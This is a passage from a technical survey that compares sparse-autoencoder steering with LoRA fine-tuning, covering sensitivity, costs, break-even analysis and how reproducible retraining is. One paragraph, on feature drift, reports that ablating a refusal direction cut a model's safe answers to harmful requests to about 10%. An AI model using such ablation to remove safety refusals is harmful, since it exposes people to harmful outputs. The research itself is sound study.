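| k (32, 64, 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Width (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered sensitivity by 14.8 percentage points on average, while the averages for the three widths differed by only 1.9 points. Reconstruction improved as sensitivity got worse, with the error at the largest width falling from 1.35 to 0.89 as k rose.

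The likely cause is that TopK keeps only the k highest-scoring features. Suppose k is 128, and on some text the 128th feature scores 0.310 and the 129th scores 0.305. A paraphrase that shifts either score by 0.01 can swap them, so the 128th feature drops out even though the activation has hardly changed. The gap at the cutoff was less than 0.01 in 10% of cases at k = 32 and in 54% at k = 128. Active features closest to the cutoff dropped out on 94.1% of paraphrases, and those furthest from it on 0.6%.

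These SAEs were trained on 10 million tokens, about a fiftieth of what Wang, Hu and colleagues used, so the exact figures may not apply to full-sized runs. Some rare features also respond to a particular wording and should stop activating when it changes. Huang and colleagues raised sensitivity by 8.8 points, with little loss of reconstruction quality, by adding a training objective that keeps a feature ranked above its closest competitors on a paraphrase.

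Low sensitivity does not harm steering by addition, which uses only the decoder direction. It matters more for methods that act only where a feature is active, such as the one Wedgwood and colleagues compared with DPO. Such a method could work on one phrasing of a request but not on another.

### Whether interpretable features steer better

Wang, Hu and colleagues tested steering directly on their 90 SAEs. For each SAE, they steered with 100 randomly chosen features and scored the model's answers with the AxBench ratings. They measured interpretability by how well the features' labels performed in the 14-passage check.

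They then compared every pair of the 90 SAEs to see whether the more interpretable one also steered better. It did in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This corresponds to a Kendall's τ of 0.298, which is roughly the share of pairs where the more interpretable SAE steered better minus the share where it steered worse.

Next, they repeated the comparison with features that were likely to steer strongly. To find these, they amplified each feature while the model read the words "From my experience," and measured the change in the probability of the most likely next token. Choosing the features with the largest changes at least doubled the average steering score on all three models, for example from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B. It also beat Arad and colleagues' output score, which reached 0.233 on that model. But among the selected features, the link with interpretability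 almost disappeared:

| L0 | τ, random features | τ, selected features |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 160 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 320 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 520 | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| 820 | −0.05 | 0.01 |
| All 90 SAEs | 0.30 | 0.08 |

Each row for a single L0 covers only 15 SAEs, and only one figure in those rows is clearly different from zero, the 0.54 for random features at an L0 of 50. The overall figure for selected features, 0.08, is also indistinguishable from zero.

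Part of the drop may be noise. For each SAE, Wang, Hu and colleagues tried several sets of selected features, some very small, and kept the best-scoring set. The highest of several noisy scores is partly due to luck, which weakens any correlation.

The steering test may also give higher scores to features with vague descriptions. One feature, described as the symbol pi in mathematical expressions, had a perfect interpretability score and a steering score of zero. Another, described as "words related to actions or processes in various contexts", had an interpretability score of 0.57 but a steering score of 1.32. Almost any sentence contains such a word, so text is much more likely to match the second description.

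Interpretability is an unreliable way to choose features for steering. Using only the most interpretable tenth of features lowered the average steering score by 35% on Gemma 2 2B and 19% on Gemma 2 9B, but raised it by 10% on Qwen2.5-3B.

### Why studies disagree about L0

Wang, Hu and colleagues' results slightly favour a low L0, though they don't recommend a particular value. SAEs that explained more of the variance in the activations, which is easier with a higher L0, tended to steer a little worse (τ = −0.195). Jørgensen and Hansen, by contrast, found that L0 made little difference to steering.

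The results may differ because the two studies chose features differently. With random features, an SAE scores well only if many of its features can steer. Jørgensen and Hansen kept their 50 best feature-tag pairs, and a dictionary with thousands of features may contain 50 good ones at almost any L0. They also used public SAEs, which mostly have a low L0, so they probably covered a much narrower L0 range than the 50 to 820 that Wang, Hu and colleagues tested.

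Neither result supports Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's suspicion that a low L0 makes steering fail, but they don't rule it out. Wang, Hu and colleagues' SAEs had half as many features as the ones that did best at an L0 of around 200, and an SAE with fewer features should have a lower best L0. A developer choosing L0 for steering therefore has no reliable rule and has to test several values.

The best design also varied between models. With selected features, BatchTopK scored 0.516 on Gemma 2 2B, while the next design scored 0.303. On Qwen2.5-3B, BatchTopK only narrowly beat JumpReLU, by 0.464 to 0.448. On Gemma 2 9B, ReLU beat BatchTopK by 0.393 to 0.353 in the main comparison, but BatchTopK scored 0.424 in a second comparison in the same paper, so small differences between designs mean little. With random features, all five designs scored between 0.117 and 0.142 on Gemma 2 2B, so a developer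 who compared designs before selecting features would have seen almost no difference. Wang, Hu and colleagues used the same learning rate throughout, so their results don't show how it affects steering.

### Settings for steering itself

Steering adds more settings after the SAE is trained, including the steering strength. The range of strengths that work can be very narrow and can differ between prompts. In one attempt to repeat the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration with an open model, a researcher steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with an Eiffel Tower feature from a public SAE. The feature's highest observed activity was 4.77. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" as if it were a large metal structure, and at 11 it produced repetitive nonsense. But when asked for business ideas, the model showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11.

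Of the many strengths tested, the best was about twice the feature's highest activity, or half the typical length of an activation at that layer. Strengths above 20, about four times the highest activity, almost always produced nonsense, although Templeton and colleagues had clamped their bridge feature to ten times its maximum. At the best strength, steering by addition averaged 0.44 on the AxBench scale, compared with 1.67 for an instruction to mention the tower. The scores were still very noisy with 50 prompts per strength, ten times as many as Wu and colleagues or Wang, Hu and colleagues used to choose their strengths.

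Clamping made the model mention the Eiffel Tower more often than addition did, without making the text less fluent. AxBench found the opposite on Gemma 2, so a developer may need to try both rules on each new model. The AxBench scores for Gemma 2 9B showed that the layer matters too. Steering eight Eiffel Tower features in four layers at once was only slightly better than steering one feature, so adding layers is not an easy way to avoid choosing one. The Eiffel Tower results cover a single concept, and other concepts may work over a wider range of settings.

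### What a sweep costs

Trying several settings multiplies the cost of training. Suppose a developer training the SAE from the earlier 12-hour example, which has 131,072 features for Llama-3.1 8B, also wants to try two smaller widths, 32,768 and 65,536, with six values of L0 at each width. The estimates below assume that all the SAEs train on one stored set of activations, and they exclude storage costs.

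| What the developer trains | SAEs | GPU-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE | 1 | 12 | $36 |
| Three widths and six values of L0 | 18 | 66 | $198 |
| The same with three seeds each | 54 | 186 | $560 |

If the language model had to run again for each SAE, the 18-SAE sweep would take about 171 GPU-hours instead of 66. Adding a second layer would nearly double the compute needed for any of these sweeps. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested only a few layers because sweeping every layer would have taken too much compute. They also tried to adjust L0 automatically during training. This worked in simulations, but in real models it needed so much tuning of its own that it was of limited use.

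One HierarchicalTopK run could replace the six L0 runs at each width, but it may not be a safe substitute. Balagansky and colleagues trained it for values of k up to 128, below the L0 of around 200 that looked best in Gemma 2 2B. Its training objective also rewards good reconstructions from very few features, and mixing reduces the error when so few are used.

Testing the SAEs for steering can take far longer than training them. Wang, Hu and colleagues report that the steering test took 15 hours per SAE on Gemma 2 2B, 16 on Qwen2.5-3B and 23 on Gemma 2 9B, using the same two GPUs as for training. For all 90 SAEs, that comes to 1,620 hours if the tests ran one at a time, compared with 114 hours of training. Using a language model to judge the answers cost about $5 more per SAE, or $450 in total.

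Much of that time is probably avoidable. Each feature needs at least 35 answers, five at each of six strengths and five more at the best strength, so 100 features need 3,500. Fifteen hours is about 15 seconds per short answer, which suggests that the code generated them one at a time rather than in large batches. A developer who wants only one behaviour can also test fewer features. Ten features would need 350 answers per SAE, or 6,300 for the 18-SAE sweep.

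A developer who uses a public SAE avoids the training sweep, but must accept the width and L0 that someone else chose and still search for a feature, a steering rule and a strength.

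## When the cost of a sparse autoencoder is repaid

A developer pays for an SAE once and can then use it to steer a model towards many behaviours, while retraining usually needs a new run for each one. Steering n behaviours costs C + nS, where C is the cost of the SAE and S is the cost of choosing a feature and a strength for one behaviour. Retraining costs nR, where R is the cost of one run. The two totals are equal when

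n = C / (R − S)

Beyond that number of behaviours, the SAE is cheaper than retraining. If S is as large as R, the SAE never becomes cheaper. In the early topic-steering experiment, steering became cheaper from the third topic. This result fits the same formula if C is the cost of the shared preparation step without the SAE.

### The cost of a LoRA run

Of the six operations per weight that full fine-tuning takes for each token, two run the model forwards, two pass the error backwards through the layers, and two work out how to change the weight. LoRA skips the last two for the original weights because they stay frozen. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from an AI company that sells fine-tuning tools, gives the exact count. For an N by N weight matrix and an adapter of rank r, full fine-tuning takes 3N² multiply-and-add steps per token, and LoRA takes

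2N² + 6Nr

With N = 4,096 and r = 16, the second term adds about 1%, so LoRA needs roughly two-thirds of the computation, or four operations per weight. This estimate leaves out the computation for comparing tokens with one another, which matters for long texts.

Training an adapter for an 8-billion-weight model on 10 million tokens therefore takes about 3.2 × 10¹⁷ operations. At the speed and price assumed for the 12-hour SAE, this would take 13 minutes and cost 67 cents. Training the SAE took 1.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, 54 times as many. The table gives this ratio for other cases, excluding the cost of choosing features.

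| SAE | Equivalent LoRA runs, 10 million tokens each | Equivalent LoRA runs, 1 million tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| Public SAE | 0 | 0 |
| 32,768 features, 123 million tokens | 3 | 33 |
| 131,072 features, with replay and sparse kernels | 8 | 78 |
| 131,072 features, 1.28 billion tokens | 54 | 540 |
| Sweep of 30 SAEs like the previous one, on shared activations | 800 | 8,000 |

If the language model had to run again for every SAE in the sweep, the last row would double. Full fine-tuning costs 1.5 times as much as LoRA, which lowers the break-even from 54 to 36. If a developer has to try five learning rates for each adapter, retraining costs five times as much and the break-even falls from 54 to 11. Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning and hardly depended on the rank, which should shorten the search.

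A larger model doesn't change the ratio much, because both routes have to run it. Let T_SAE and T_LoRA be the numbers of training tokens, P the model's weights, f the share of them needed to reach the chosen layer, d the length of an activation and F the dictionary width. Dividing one cost formula by the other gives

C / R = (T_SAE / T_LoRA) × (f/2 + 3dF/P)

For the 8-billion-weight example, this is 128 × 0.42, or about 54. For layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, with the same number of features and tokens, it is about 46. The ratio of tokens matters most, and 128 is not extreme. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) trained an SAE for Gemma 2 2B on 2 billion tokens and LoRA adapters for the same model on 15 million, a ratio of 133.

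### Choosing a feature for each behaviour

Jørgensen and Hansen generated 400 answers for every feature. If each answer takes 150 tokens, including the prompt, that is 60,000 tokens and about 10¹⁵ operations per feature on an 8-billion-weight model. This is 0.3% of the computation for the larger LoRA run, so the break-even stays at 54. But a developer who wants one behaviour may have to test several candidate features. Testing 50 would take 4.8 × 10¹⁶ operations, which raises the break-even to 63. It would also take more computation than a 1-million-token LoRA run, so steering would save no computation compared with a run of that size, even if training the SAE took none.

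Operation counts understate how long the selection step takes, because a GPU generates text one token at a time and spends much of that time loading weights from memory. Jørgensen and Hansen report that for most forums, their whole experiment fits within 24 hours on one H100 machine. With 50 pairs per experiment, that is up to 29 minutes a pair, including the labelling. Training an adapter should take 13 minutes at the assumed speed, so selection may well be slower.

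Steering also requires rating the answers. At the price Wang, Hu and colleagues paid for ratings by a language model, 400 answers would cost 57 cents to rate. Steering would then save only 10 cents per behaviour compared with the 67-cent LoRA run, so a $36 SAE would need several hundred behaviours to pay for itself. This comparison slightly overstates the relative cost of steering, because a careful developer would test the adapter too, and testing six strengths with five prompts each would need only 30 answers.

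Steering did best against LoRA when there were only a few dozen examples, but retraining on so few takes almost no computation. Fifty pairs of 200 tokens each, repeated ten times, make 100,000 training tokens, which take eight seconds of GPU time. A developer who trained an SAE to avoid runs that small would have to steer more than 7,000 behaviours to save as much GPU time as training the SAE took. With so few examples, the reason to steer is a better result, not the negligible saving in computation.

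### The cost of every token

Adding one direction to an activation of 4,096 numbers takes 4,096 additions, while an 8-billion-weight model performs about 16 billion operations on each token. Running an entire SAE with 131,072 features adds another 2.1 billion operations, or 13%. Jørgensen and Hansen's clamping equations use the encoder once and the decoder twice, so following them literally would add 20%. The one-feature formula gives the same result with almost none of the extra computation.

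If a method needs the whole SAE, it uses as much extra computation as a 10-million-token LoRA run after about 150 million tokens of use. A busy service could process that many tokens quickly. A method that adds only a single direction would take tens of trillions of tokens to use as much. Real software can be much less efficient than one would expect from these counts, as the delay on each token in the early topic-steering experiment showed.

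A LoRA adapter merged into the weights doesn't slow the model, but each merged behaviour needs its own copy of the model, about 16 gigabytes in this example. A developer can instead keep one copy and load the adapters separately, which at rank 16 adds about 0.5% to the computation. Thinking Machines points out that a single server can hold many adapters and use different ones for different requests. A steering direction takes up 8 kilobytes, compared with nearly 90 megabytes for the adapter. This difference could matter to a service with thousands of behaviours but hardly to one with ten.

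Prompting takes no compute to set up. Processing a 50-token instruction takes about 8 × 10¹¹ operations, so the model could process it 400,000 times with the compute that one LoRA run required, and 21 million times with the compute that the SAE required.

### Public SAEs

The developer pays nothing for training if someone else has released a suitable SAE, and by late 2026 many open models had one. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, covers every layer of seven models, with 72 SAEs for Qwen3-8B alone. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) also covers every layer, for Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion weights. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* (2025) covers one layer of each model. Feature labels are often free too. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAEs and their feature labels, reports in *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal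 Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* that it has added Goodfire's SAE for the 70-billion-weight model and support for steering with it.

A good recommendation can also save a lot of testing by replacing a sweep. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* advises people who want to steer behavioural traits to start with the SAEs that have 262,000 features and an L0 of about 30 to 60, though Chanin and Garriga-Alonso would probably consider that L0 too low.

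Reusing public SAEs also has drawbacks. Qwen-Scope's SAEs are for the base versions of six of its seven models, whereas most applications use versions trained to follow instructions. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) offers SAEs for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, trained on public text, whereas the Qwen team used private data. Public SAEs also need their input in different forms. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 need centred and rescaled activations, and that Qwen-Scope leaves out unusually large activations without giving the exact cut-off. Preparing the input incorrectly would give wrong readings of a feature's activity, which affects clamping and feature selection. It would matter less for adding a direction, where the main risk is choosing the wrong strength.

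### When the model changes

A developer that releases a new version of its model may have to pay for another SAE, though there is fairly encouraging evidence that an existing SAE can still work after fine-tuning. *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) found that SAEs from the base versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B worked almost as well on the chat versions, except on the fewer than 1% of activations that had extreme sizes. The SAE for the first Gemma 2B did not transfer, and that model's base and chat weights differed unusually widely. *Gemma Scope* later reported good transfer for Gemma 2. Wang, Jiang and colleagues also found good transfer for Dream-7B, which generates text by a different method, except at the deepest layer they tested.

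These tests measure how well an SAE reconstructs activations, but steering also depends on picking the right feature. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found that, across six models, SAEs trained on the base version reconstructed the chat version's activations about 7–9% worse. They also ranked the features of one Gemma 2 2B SAE by how much more active each was on harmful requests than on harmless ones, first in the base model and then in the chat model. Only 5 features ranked in the top 64 for both models.

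They combined the 64 features in each list into a single direction and applied it to the chat model. Removing the direction chosen on the chat model cut the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while removing the one chosen on the base model cut it to about 70%. Adding the chat-model direction made the model refuse harmless requests about half the time, compared with less than 5% for the base-model direction. The developer can therefore keep the SAE and avoid incurring C again, but has to incur S again for each behaviour. Refusal is a hard case because a base model rarely refuses, and a behaviour that the base and chat models share might need less rework.

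Even light fine-tuning can change which features are active. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained Gemma 3 1B on 2,000 examples of a reasoning task. At layer 22, the activations before and after training had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 means the same direction, but the similarity of their SAE feature values was only 0.557. At layer 7, the feature similarity was 0.874. One likely reason is that a small shift in an activation can move many features across their thresholds. Chopra did not test steering, and a decoder direction might still steer the model toward its concept even when the encoder no longer detects that concept reliably.

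Removing weights to make a model smaller causes similar problems if done crudely. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that a public SAE for Gemma 3 1B left 1.1% of the variance unexplained in the original model, 2.4% after a method called Wanda removed half the weights, and 7.7% when the smallest half were removed instead.

Updating an SAE takes much less training than replacing it. Kissane and colleagues continued training their Mistral SAE on 5 million tokens from the chat model and matched the reconstruction of one trained from scratch on 800 million. McDougall and colleagues also started from the base SAEs when they made theirs for instruction-tuned models. In the 12-hour example, training on 5 million tokens would take about three minutes, a fifth of what a LoRA run takes. A developer with four fine-tuned versions of one model could therefore adapt one SAE to all of them,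 which would lower the break-even from 54 behaviours to about 14 per version if retraining required a new adapter for each version. Kissane and colleagues did not check whether the updated features were as easy to interpret.

A new base model usually needs a new SAE, but it also needs new adapters, so the break-even point has to be calculated separately for each generation of models. An SAE is less likely to repay its cost when a generation is short and the developer needs only a few behaviours. Even then, some of the old work may carry over. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, converted SAEs from a small model for use in a larger one and found that starting from a converted SAE could halve the cost of training the larger model's SAE.

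### Access and shared uses

A developer can steer a model with an SAE only if they can read and change its activations. Outside researchers could fine-tune GPT-4o to write insecure code without having its weights, because OpenAI sold fine-tuning as a service, but they couldn't have trained an SAE on its activations. Customers of a closed model can often choose only between prompting and whatever fine-tuning the owner offers.

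A developer who does have access may want the SAE for other reasons. *Qwen-Scope* describes using the same SAEs to find overlap between benchmarks, detect toxic text, generate safety training data and improve retraining. During fine-tuning, an extra penalty on features for the wrong language made models less likely to switch languages mid-answer. During reinforcement learning, steering the model to repeat itself produced examples of this rare fault for it to learn to avoid. If four projects share the SAE's cost equally, steering has to recover only a quarter of it, and the number of behaviours needed to do so falls from 54 to about 14. But this split is fair only if the other three projects would have been worth paying for.

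It can be hard to count the behaviours a project needs to steer. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes nine SAEs, each trained on 200 million tokens, for a project to steer five traits, and concludes that the five were really one. Running the language model once over 200 million tokens takes nearly as much compute as ten LoRA runs of 10 million tokens each, two for each of the five traits.

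### Labour and quality

At these prices, people's time probably costs more than the computation. Suppose, hypothetically, that an engineer needs 20 hours to train and check an SAE, and that finding a feature takes one hour while collecting examples for fine-tuning takes five. By the same formula, the SAE recovers those 20 hours after five behaviours. The saving disappears if the examples already exist, or if choosing a feature also requires them, as it did for Jørgensen and Hansen. Whether an SAE is worth training can therefore depend on the developer's circumstances. *From Weights to Activations* (2026), a survey of ways to adapt models, lists the ability to add or remove a feature without retraining as an advantage of SAE steering. This is also useful, although an unmerged adapter is just as easy to remove.

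The formula also treats the two routes as equally good, which they were not on AxBench. Suppose steering works for only a share p of the behaviours and the developer trains an adapter for the rest. The total cost is then C + n(S + (1 − p)R), and the break-even becomes

n = C / (pR − S)

If steering works half the time, the number of behaviours needed to repay the SAE's cost rises from 54 to about 108. Even a free SAE saves money only when the cost of trying steering (S) is less than the cost of retraining (R) multiplied by the probability that steering works (p). This condition is easy to meet when the alternative is a large fine-tuning run, but much harder when the run is small.

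Steering without an SAE has no such cost to recover. McDougall and colleagues, who built one of the largest public collections of SAEs, acknowledge that good SAE suites are still expensive compared with plain steering vectors. Wu and colleagues trained a ReFT-r1 direction for about $0.008, so the $36 spent on one SAE would pay for about 4,500 such directions.

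## How reproducible retraining is

A developer who repeats a fine-tuning run usually gets a model with a similar average score, but it may answer a noticeable share of individual questions differently. There are four main reasons why a repeat can go differently:

- The seed changes the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of any new parts, such as a LoRA adapter.
- GPUs round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next.
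- The original developer may not have published the data or the settings.
- A company that hosts the model may replace it.

Recording the seed is easy, and engineers can remove the rounding differences, though this makes training slower. But an outsider cannot recover missing data or a model that its owner has withdrawn.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of correct answers. Dodge and colleagues drew attention to its sensitivity to starting weights and data order in 2020. More recent work also counts how many individual answers change. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fully fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a text-classification model from 2019, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. The table shows six of them:

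| Task | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between runs (points) | Answers that differ between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQP (are two questions duplicates?) | 92.0% | 0.07 | 4.0% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 94.5% | 0.16 | 3.2% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 85.1% | 0.24 | 5.2% |
| WiC (does a word have the same meaning twice?) | 68.4% | 2.83 | 20.9% |
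| COPA (choosing a cause or an effect) | 73.2% | 12.83 | 32.4% |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 69.6% | 18.22 | 28.2% |

On QQP, accuracy hardly changes between runs, but two runs still disagree on 4% of answers. Accuracy stays similar because about as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The runs share most of their mistakes. Two BoolQ models with 85% accuracy disagree on 5% of questions, whereas they would disagree on about 25% (2 × 0.85 × 0.15) if their errors were independent.

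The large spread on RTE probably means that some runs failed outright. Three runs at 85% and two at 47%, which is no better than guessing, would give almost exactly the average and spread in the table. A developer would notice such a failure and train again, but the 4% of changed answers on QQP are much harder to notice.

Results for a newer classifier are similar. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports that two fine-tunes of ModernBERT-large on the same full dataset disagreed on 9.5% of held-out decisions. Both classifiers are far smaller than the chat models people usually want to steer, so these percentages may not apply to larger models.

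### LoRA

The most striking LoRA result comes from a much larger model. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a Qwen model with 36 billion weights to reason in Greek. They ran the same configuration three times, changing only the seed:

| Measure | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 76.2 | 68.7 | 76.4 |
| Logic score | 56.2 | 35.6 | 54.0 |
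| Answers without the requested final line | 10% | 41% | 3% |
| Greek in the reasoning (maximum 1.00) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The 7.7-point range was larger than the effect of any change they had made to the data or training recipe. They calculated that reliably detecting a 3.2-point difference between two recipes would take about 40 runs of each. But three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. The measured standard deviation was 4.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.3 to 27.7.

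Other LoRA runs vary much less. In *AQLoRA*, Islam (2026) trained adapters for Qwen2.5-7B on about 170,000 common-sense questions. Over three seeds, the standard method for compressed models averaged 88.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. The spread therefore depends heavily on the model, the task and how answers are marked.

Reproducibility also depends on the adapter's settings. For a 60-million-weight model that writes database queries, *How Small Can You Go?* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 6.3 points at rank 2, 1.3 at rank 32 and 0.8 for full fine-tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning over 15 seeds each. At the learning rates fixed in advance, 10 of the 15 LoRA runs on one model scored below the worst full fine-tuning run. At the rates selected later, every LoRA run came within a point of the full fine-tuning median.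 Some of the low scores that look like bad luck with seeds therefore come from a poor learning rate.

Mislabeled training data can also make the seed matter more. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes four fine-tuning runs of Llama-2 on a dataset with 40% of its labels flipped. Depending on the seed, a run could reach a robust solution or collapse.

Islam's results also show that variance estimates from three runs can be misleading. With three seeds per method on the small model phi-1.5, the variance of one method was 71 times that of another. The ratio fell to 1.9 with four seeds and 1.2 with six. Most estimates of seed variation in language models use three runs, so they are better evidence that variation exists than of how large it is.

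### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each run trains on different generated answers, which adds randomness. GRPO, a common method, compares several answers to the same question.

Five papers from 2026 each include three repeated runs. *The Illusion of Diversity*, *Bringing Value Models Back* and *When Correct Solutions Repeat* cover mathematics. *MLToolBench* covers machine-learning development by a 35-billion-weight model, and *WinDOM* finding items on a computer screen.

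| Source | Test | Result over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | Six mathematics tests, 1.5-billion-weight model | Average 48.4%, standard deviation 0.46 points |
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | The same tests, 7-billion-weight model | Average 58.9%, standard deviation 0.44 points |
| *Bringing Value Models Back* | Average of six mathematics tests | 49.5% to 50.2% |
| *When Correct Solutions Repeat* | AIME, a mathematics competition, one attempt per problem | 7.6% to 8.7% |
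| *When Correct Solutions Repeat* | AIME, at least one success in 256 attempts | 43.3% to 47.8% |
| *MLToolBench* | Tasks similar to the training tasks | 46.8% to 48.8% |
| *WinDOM* | Three screen tests | Ranges of 0.4 to 0.9 points |

Average scores are fairly steady in reinforcement learning, even though it has more sources of randomness than supervised fine-tuning. Scores on individual tests vary more. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, the six-test average varied by 0.7 points and the 2024 AIME score by 2.3.

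These figures cover only the last stage of training. The *MLToolBench* and *WinDOM* runs each started from one shared checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), so the figures leave out any variation from the supervised training before it. The figures are also averages, which can stay the same while individual answers change.

Preference training may make results more consistent between seeds. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares five training routes on three models, with three seeds for each. The spread between seeds varied about sixfold across models and routes. DPO, a form of preference training, generally reduced the spread, but its effect on later GRPO training depended on the model.

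### Repeating pretraining

Repeated pretraining runs show how much the results of a full retraining can vary by chance. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) collects 50 runs of the Pythia models, ten for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy was similar across random seeds, except in two runs of the largest model, where the training loss suddenly jumped.

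The models agreed much less on individual answers. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. On questions with four equally common answers, chance agreement is 25%, so two models with this κ give the same answer about 62% of the time. These models are tiny, and larger ones may agree more. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* that larger models became more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never did.

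Fine-tuning a shared base model should cause less variation than pretraining again, because much of the divergence happens early. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş et al., 2025) found that a tiny disturbance at the start of training reliably made two otherwise identical runs diverge, and that this sensitivity faded quickly as training continued. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo et al., 2026) found that repeating pretraining with the same seed changed which requests a model refused nearly as much as using a new seed did. Using a new seed in later training had far less effect.

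### Why the same seed can give a different result

The same seed can lead to different models because computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they are added can change the total. Language models often use BF16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 is added to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1 again.

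Such an error matters when two possible next tokens are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another, "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the model chose a different word, and everything it wrote afterwards could differ.

They tested four models on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size (the number of requests processed together), always choosing the most likely token. For a 7-billion-weight reasoning model, accuracy on the 30-problem 2024 AIME had a standard deviation of 9.15 points (fewer than three problems) in BF16 and zero in 32-bit arithmetic. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard deviation was 1.04 points in BF16 and 0.12 in 32-bit. They propose storing the weights in 16 bits but calculating in 32.

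Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of additions partly to the timing of parallel calculations on GPUs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) disputes this for text generation, since repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives identical results. According to the post, outputs vary mainly because GPU routines add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. On a public service, batch size depends on how many other people are using the service.

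The company asked a 235-billion-weight Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, again always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With routines that keep the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, an improved version of these routines took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

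Two training runs can also differ even on the same machine with the same batches, because a common routine for the backward pass adds numbers in whatever order the parallel calculations finish. This effect can be as large as that of changing the seed. In Islam's experiments on phi-1.5, the standard deviation was 0.24 points across three runs with the same seed and 0.25 across six runs with different seeds. But the effect was much smaller in *LODESTAR* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to train a prompting component for a frozen model. Repeating a run with the same seed changed the average score by 0.001, while runs on training data built with different seeds had a standard deviation of 0.0054.

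Engineers are making exact repetition more practical. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that generates text at normal speed, periodically recalculates the latest tokens in a fixed way and goes back if they don't match. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) notes that Thinking Machines and another project have extended deterministic generation to fully reproducible reinforcement learning, and describes exact reproducibility as a "tractable engineering problem". These methods let a developer repeat a particular run exactly, but changing the seed, GPU or software version can still change the result.

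### Missing recipes and changing models

Repeating a training run exactly requires its data, settings and starting model. Zhou and colleagues could not match the published RoBERTa scores exactly, because some settings were missing and their training script differed from the original. They also had to drop two tasks, partly because one of the models they needed was unpublished.

If a provider replaces a hosted model, a developer who fine-tuned the old one through the provider's service can't run the same training again, even with careful records. Customers can sometimes detect the change, but that doesn't bring the old model back. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes earlier work that compares outputs to spot a switch to a cheaper or less precise version.

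### Behaviour nobody tested

Two fine-tunes can both show the behaviour a developer wanted but differ in behaviour the developer never checked. Training rewards a model for matching the examples, and many different sets of weights match them about equally well. The examples do little to determine how the model behaves in other situations, so the random seed can have more influence there.

The three Greek fine-tunes, for example, all reasoned in Greek as intended, but the share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%. Anyone who tested only the language would have judged the three runs equally successful. The fault would have appeared later, perhaps when another program failed to read the answers.

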